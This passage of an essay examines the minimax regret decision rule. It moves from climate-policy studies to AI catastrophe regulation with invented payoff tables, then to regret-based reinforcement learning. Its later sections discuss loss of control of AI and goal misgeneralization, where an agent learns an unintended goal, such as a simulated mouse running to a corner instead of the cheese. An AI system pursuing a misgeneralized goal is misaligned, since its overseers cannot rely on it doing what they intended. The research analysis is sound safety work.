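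However, the 2% figure depends on the list of rates. If 1% is dropped, applying the minimax regret rule to the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues published selects a path designed for 3%, with a largest regret of 0.13. The study therefore supports using a rate near the low end of whatever range people take seriously more strongly than it supports 2% in particular. The baseline also contributes to the asymmetry. It assumes high fossil fuel use through this century and a plateau until 2150, and under one of the six models, warming without abatement eventually reaches 14.7°C. The study's appendix describes the appropriate baseline as highly uncertain.

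Treating the discount rate as a state is unusual, because the rate is partly an ethical question about what people today owe later generations, and no future observation will reveal the correct answer. DeCanio and colleagues argue that the rule can still serve as a compromise, since it limits how far the policy falls short by any one group's standards. Savage made a similar argument for groups that disagree about probabilities, and both arguments ignore how many people hold each view. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, still considers the rule a reasonable way to make climate policy without the "extreme conservatism" of maximin. He is also strongly concerned that the earlier work measured welfare by world output and so ignored how income is distributed.

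### One hundred model structures

The largest of these studies is Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 model structures by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs, and five damage functions, which convert warming into economic loss. They assigned probabilities to the uncertain parameters within each structure and averaged over them, but assigned none to the structures themselves.

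For each of the 100 structures, Rennels and colleagues found the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare if that structure is correct. They then tested each of these 100 candidate policies in every structure, which gave 10,000 results.

The minimax regret policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050 and removes carbon from the air after that. About 80% of the candidate policies reach zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also computed the path that maximises average welfare when all 100 structures are equally likely, which reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C, so the policy mainly removes the hottest outcomes.

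As in the 2022 study, emitting too much carbon and emitting too little have very different consequences. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much, more than four decades of emissions at the present rate, causes about four times the average regret of emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. Minimax regret therefore strongly favours early cuts.

Most of the extreme regrets come from one kind of damage function. In four of the five functions, warming in a given year lowers only that year's output. In the fifth, which Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated in 2015, warming slows economic growth, so the losses compound. If warming lowers each year's output by 1%, the economy after fifty years is 1% smaller than it would have been without warming, but if warming cuts annual growth from 2% to 1%, the economy is about 39% smaller.

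The growth function appears in 20 of the 100 structures, and these make up most of the cases with the highest regret. Over the study's period, which runs to 2300, the original function would give cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gains of up to thousands of times their baseline output, so Rennels and colleagues capped the gains at 500%, a looser limit than the 100% in earlier work. They do not report a run without the growth function, so it is unclear how much later the minimax regret policy would reach zero if warming only reduced the level of output. I expect the date would move, because the rule depends on the worst cases and most of them use this function.

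The structures also cover damage more widely than abatement costs. There are five damage functions, but both versions of abatement costs come from the DICE model and differ only in whether net carbon removal becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. Parameters vary within each version, but no structure represents a world in which political or technical obstacles make fast decarbonisation far more expensive than DICE allows. Adding one could raise the regret of cutting emissions too fast. Rennels and colleagues say that a shortage of usable cost functions limited their choice. They also left out climate tipping points, which might raise the regret of cutting too slowly.

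Near-duplicate damage functions affect minimax regret less than they affect equal weighting. Two of the five damage functions come from a single meta-analysis, so equal weighting gives that meta-analysis 40% of the weight.

### How much comes from the rule itself

Rennels and colleagues checked whether their result depends on using maximum regret. The candidate policy with the lowest *mean* regret follows nearly the same path as the minimax regret policy until 2050, with slightly slower cuts, and reaches zero in the same year. It then waits several decades longer before removing more carbon than the world emits. They conclude that the near-term advice does not depend much on the form of regret. A higher discount rate generally made the candidate policies less strict, but the preference for early cuts remained.

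The check on mean regret also raises a problem for the comparison with equal weighting. The path with the lowest average regret also has the highest average payoff, so equal weighting would also pick a path that reaches zero in 2050 if it had to choose from the same 100 candidates. Rennels and colleagues found the path that reaches zero nearly thirty years later by searching all feasible paths, and they did not add it to the candidates. Adding it would have left every existing regret unchanged, because each structure's best path was already included, and the later path would have had the lowest mean regret.

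Some of the thirty-year gap, and perhaps most of it, therefore comes from comparing a choice among 100 paths with a choice among all feasible paths, rather than from regret aversion. A fair comparison would apply minimax regret to all feasible paths too. Average welfare may also differ little between paths that reach zero in very different years, in which case the year of reaching zero is a poor summary of the disagreement. The evidence that under-abatement can be much costlier than over-abatement depends on the damage functions but not on this comparison.

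Each of the policies is a fixed path chosen at the start, whereas a real government could speed up or slow down after twenty years of new evidence. This matters for a rule that guards against large mistakes, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Governments can relax cuts that prove excessive, although they cannot recover the money already spent. But much of the warming from excess emissions would last for centuries unless carbon removal became practical on a huge scale.

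All of these studies also assume that their list of possible states includes the true one. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that we have no justification for thinking that one of the six climate models in the 2021 and 2022 studies is correct. If warming may exceed every model's forecast, they write, those studies are "too optimistic". They propose adding a residual state for whatever the list leaves out and multiplying each state's regrets by a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these weights do not have to sum to one.

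Suppose that in the listed states a gradual policy can be better than an aggressive one by up to 10 and worse by up to 6. Minimax regret picks the gradual policy because its largest regret is 6, compared with 10 for the aggressive policy. Now add a residual state in which the aggressive policy is never worse and could be better by up to 40. If the listed states have weight 1 and the residual state has weight m, the gradual policy's largest weighted regret is the larger of 6 and 40m, while the aggressive policy's is still 10. The rule switches to the aggressive policy once m exceeds one quarter. Dominitz and Manski present this as a way to make the precautionary principle precise, but concede that a decision maker may find it difficult to choose m.

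## Arguments about AI catastrophe, 2020s

Savage's rule rarely appears by name in arguments about AI catastrophe. Three web searches and three preprint searches turned up only one paper that applies it to AI catastrophe policy. More authors argue from maximin or recommend "no-regrets" policies, both of which are easy to mistake for minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases.

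*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the main scenario, safety research gets 5% of the computing power, and the company goes from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. Gan puts the probability of losing control of AI along the way at 75%, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

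In this model, a regulator has to fix how computing power is divided before learning how well safety research works. The acts are the possible divisions, and the states are different accounts of how safety research reduces the danger. Regret is how much worse each division does than the one an informed regulator would have chosen. Gan finds that committing in advance causes little regret in the cases tested, unless safety research also makes models more capable. This is a real use of Savage's rule, but only on the narrow question of how to divide computing power, not on whether to build the AI at all.

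Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers worst cases but does not use regret. In it, a regulator promises to cap monthly risk and limit delay, and must keep both promises even at the lowest plausible productivity of safety research. If all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as expected, enough protection takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as expected. Dominitz and Manski discuss minimax regret in a paper on superintelligence, but they apply it to missing data, not to catastrophe.

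"No-regrets" usually describes a policy that is worth having in every state. Such a policy is better than doing nothing, and showing this does not require Savage's rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting about what "no-regrets" actions the US government could take to prepare for misuse or loss of control. *Foom Liability*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, uses a slightly weaker standard, favouring policies that help greatly if the risk of runaway self-improvement by an AI is high and cost little if it is low. Minimax regret tends to select such policies, but so do maximin and, for many probabilities, expected value.

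### Proceed, restrict or halt

An example with invented payoffs shows how the rule would apply to the basic dispute. In it, AI is either safe or dangerous, and a government can either allow development or restrict it.

| Act | AI safe | AI dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

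Minimax regret and maximin both favor Restrict. With two acts and two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as maximizing expected value with the states equally likely. Expected value favors Restrict only if the probability of danger is above 80/1,080, or about 7.4%. Someone who put that probability at 1% would expect 89 from Proceed and 19.8 from Restrict, and would think minimax regret gives up a lot of expected value to protect against danger.

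Now suppose restriction barely works, because other countries carry on or developers evade it, and its payoff is −950 if AI is dangerous. Restrict still has a regret of 80 if AI is safe, but Proceed has a regret of only 50 if AI is dangerous, so minimax regret picks Proceed. Maximin still picks Restrict, giving up 80 if AI is safe to reduce the loss by 5% if AI is dangerous. Anderson and Zachary criticize minimax cost in infrastructure planning for the same reason.

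However, the −950 may already be an average over success and failure, based on a 5% chance that restriction prevents a loss of 1,000. An analyst who can't estimate that chance should list success and failure as separate states, as with climate policies that may fail. Proceed then has a regret of 1,000 in the state where AI is dangerous and restriction would have worked. Restrict's largest regret is still 80, so Restrict is again the minimax regret choice. The choice therefore depends on whether a weak policy is known to have a small effect or has an unknown chance of a large one.

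Adding a third act can also change which act the rule recommends. Suppose restriction has a value of −950 if AI is dangerous, and a global halt has a value of −100 if AI is safe and −800 if it is dangerous.

| Act | AI safe | AI dangerous | Largest regret without Halt | Largest regret with Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Restrict | 20 | −950 | 80 | 150 |
| Halt | −100 | −800 | – | 200 |

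Adding Halt raises the best payoff in the dangerous state by 150, which adds 150 to the regret of the other two acts there. Restrict now has the lowest maximum regret, so the added option changes the choice even though it is not chosen itself. This menu dependence is odd here because Restrict does not have the highest expected payoff at any probability of danger. Proceed has the highest expected payoff when that probability is below one half, and Halt does when it is above one half. At exactly one half, Proceed and Halt both have an expected payoff of −450 and Restrict has −465.

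Whether Halt is an option depends on who is deciding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A group of major powers negotiating a treaty could reasonably count that as one of its options. A single government can't bring about a global halt alone, so it should compare only Proceed and Restrict, and with these payoffs it would proceed. The group and the single government could therefore reach different conclusions about restriction even if they agreed on all the facts and values.

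Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad, but the rule can fail to rank acts when losses are infinite. If Proceed has a payoff of minus infinity in the dangerous state and Restrict has a payoff of 0, the rule favors Restrict, however much finite benefit it gives up in other states. But if restriction might fail, there is a state in which both acts have a payoff of minus infinity. Regret there is minus infinity minus itself, which is undefined. Each act might also lead to extinction in a state where the other would have prevented it. Restriction might, for example, deprive the world of an AI system that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. Both acts then have infinite maximum regret, and the rule can't rank them. Weighting losses by probability doesn't help, since a 1% chance of an infinite loss is then as bad as a 10% chance. Using the rule in such cases requires giving extinction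 a finite value, and the result may depend on that value.

### Arguments from maximin

The law professor Matthew Tokson makes the clearest appeal to maximin. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he responds to critics who say governments should not act on AI risks that nobody can quantify. He argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst case, and that AI is a prime example. He describes California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

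Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds extremely capable AI, that it is misaligned with human goals, and that it then displaces humanity. This weakens the case for maximin, because people who accept such estimates can use expected value. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh describes a survey of 2,778 researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Even that difference could matter, because in the first table Proceed has the higher expected payoff at 5% (45 against 19) and Restrict has it at 10% (18 against −10).

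Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevents outweigh the harms. Minimax regret would fit this concession better than maximin, the rule he uses, because maximin ignores that comparison. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI. It relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which also concerns worst cases, rather than on Savage's rule.

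In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) builds on Gardiner's defence of precaution and finds maximin most reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and little is lost by avoiding it. He doubts that AI regulation always meets the second condition, since eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In one of his examples, the first option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and the second yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first. If both options do well in the same state, minimax regret favours the second, because its payoff can be at most 1 lower than the first's, while the first's can be 5 lower than the second's.

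Sunstein says that the right choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the first option looks much better. Minimax regret accounts for this only if the payoffs do, and it would switch to the first option only if the second option's worst case were below −10 instead of −6. Sunstein recommends roughly balancing how bad the worst case is against what maximin gives up, which needs no probabilities. With two options, this is close to comparing regrets, although he does not adopt minimax regret.

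Sunstein's budget objection applies to both rules. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing a few of them and have nothing left for hazards that are less severe but 90% likely. A government that applied minimax regret to each hazard separately would also approve far too much spending. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

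In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the environmental lawyer Daniel Farber (2022) includes runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify. He favours α-maxmin, which scores a policy by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. He says it can be understood as an attempt to minimise regret about both disasters and missed opportunities. But it differs from Savage's rule because it scores each policy using only that policy's own results. In the table with Halt, an α of one half gives Proceed −450 and Restrict −465, and removing Halt would not change either number.

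### The regret of delay

Restriction looks attractive in these examples because its largest regret is only 80. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could greatly harm existing people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when 1,400(1 − x) is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

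This is an expected value argument, but minimax regret would favour launching even more readily. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching has a regret of 40 years if it proves fatal, whereas never launching has a regret of 1,360 years if a launch would have been safe. The rule doesn't use the probability of disaster, so it would pick launching even if that probability were 99%.

The result changes if waiting is an option. Suppose people have a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, so about 22% of those alive today would die during a ten-year wait. Safety research during that time might make a launch succeed that would otherwise have been fatal. The payoffs below are average years of life remaining.

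| Act | Safe now or later | Safe only after the wait | Never safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,099 |
| Wait ten years, then launch | 1,099 | 1,099 | 9 | 301 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Waiting now has a much lower maximum regret. Bostrom, who uses probabilities, also finds that some delay is often worthwhile, typically a few years at most. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

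All these figures leave out future generations, as Bostrom makes clear. Including them would greatly increase the regret of a fatal launch, because extinction would prevent every later life, while a ten-year wait would prevent very few. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that almost no reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would realise how heavily its conclusion depends on its modelling assumptions. The most important of these is probably whose lives to count, and no decision rule can settle that.

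Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a different way to limit the losses from caution. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if necessary, and they argue that this would have little effect on innovation. They do not use Savage's rule, but it would often support their proposal. Suppose that building capacity has a payoff of 95 if AI is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, because the government acts a little late. When this policy is added to the first Proceed and Restrict table, its largest regret is 50, so it beats Restrict, whose largest regret is 80. If the government acted so late that the payoff fell below −80, Restrict would win. The case for waiting to regulate therefore depends mainly on whether the danger would become clear in time.

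### Probabilities, thresholds and remote cases

Calculations that use probabilities can also support strong precautions. Leigh reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones (2025), based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's baseline version supports spending more than 8%. The sums are large because even small reductions in risk are valuable. If a life is worth $10 million, as US regulators roughly assume, lowering one person's risk of death by one chance in 10,000 is worth $1,000.

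Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. He argues that officials have to decide, and that their decisions imply probabilities whether or not they state any. He would have agencies weigh expected costs and benefits and add a written justification, because calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses are unreliable. Sunstein responds to this kind of argument by noting that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. Probabilities inferred this way may describe a choice without giving any reason to trust it.

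In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine another alternative, robust satisficing. A decision maker using it looks for an option that does well enough across many states, instead of one that is best by some measure. If "well enough" means at least 0 in both states of the first table, Restrict passes and Proceed fails. Adding a third option can't change whether either of them passes, so the test avoids menu dependence. But someone has to set the threshold, and at 10 neither option would pass. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the approach relies on hidden probabilities. Counting the states in which an option does well in effect gives each state equal weight, so splitting a state can change the result.

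*Rebooting AI Governance* recommends this approach for AI policy. Researchers would simulate how developers, governments and the public behave in tens of thousands of scenarios, and look for policies with satisfactory results in a wide range of them. The research proposal has only a rough sketch of a model and no results so far.

A common objection to minimax regret is that it gives too much weight to remote worst cases. This is true, but remote best cases can have just as much influence. If the first table included a state in which AI is so beneficial that Proceed yields 5,000 and Restrict still yields 20, Restrict's largest regret would rise from 80 to 4,980. The rule would then switch to Proceed, however improbable that state was. Maximin's choice would not change. An opponent of regulation could therefore exploit minimax regret as easily as a supporter could, by describing a beneficial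 enough future.

### Minimax regret as a training objective

Minimax regret is more established in training AI systems than in AI policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) uses regret to choose training environments for reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns how to act by trial and error. The method trains two agents together with a generator that builds the environments. It estimates regret as the amount by which the second agent outscores the first, and rewards the generator for making that gap large. This favors environments that are hard for the first agent but not impossible, since an impossible one leaves no gap.

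Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences within either group. That policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap, so the rule rejects it. Maximin can miss the successful policy if there is an environment where no policy can succeed. Expected value can miss it too, as in one of their examples, where the reliable policy averages 75 and five others average 80. A policy can average 80 by scoring 100 in four environments and 0 in a fifth.

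*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Michael Dennis and others, applies minimax regret to a safety problem. An agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner in 9,999 of every 10,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner has an average reward of 0.9999, so training to maximize average reward does almost nothing to correct it. However, its largest regret is 1, because it gets no reward in the rare maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

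"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes maximum regret. In experiments in small, computer-generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn environments learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not find the minimax regret policy in every case.

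The guarantee also assumes that the reward correctly expresses what the designer wants, and that the possible training environments include some in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, running to the corner has zero regret. Regret is much harder to measure outside a small maze, because measuring it requires estimating how well the best possible policy would have done.
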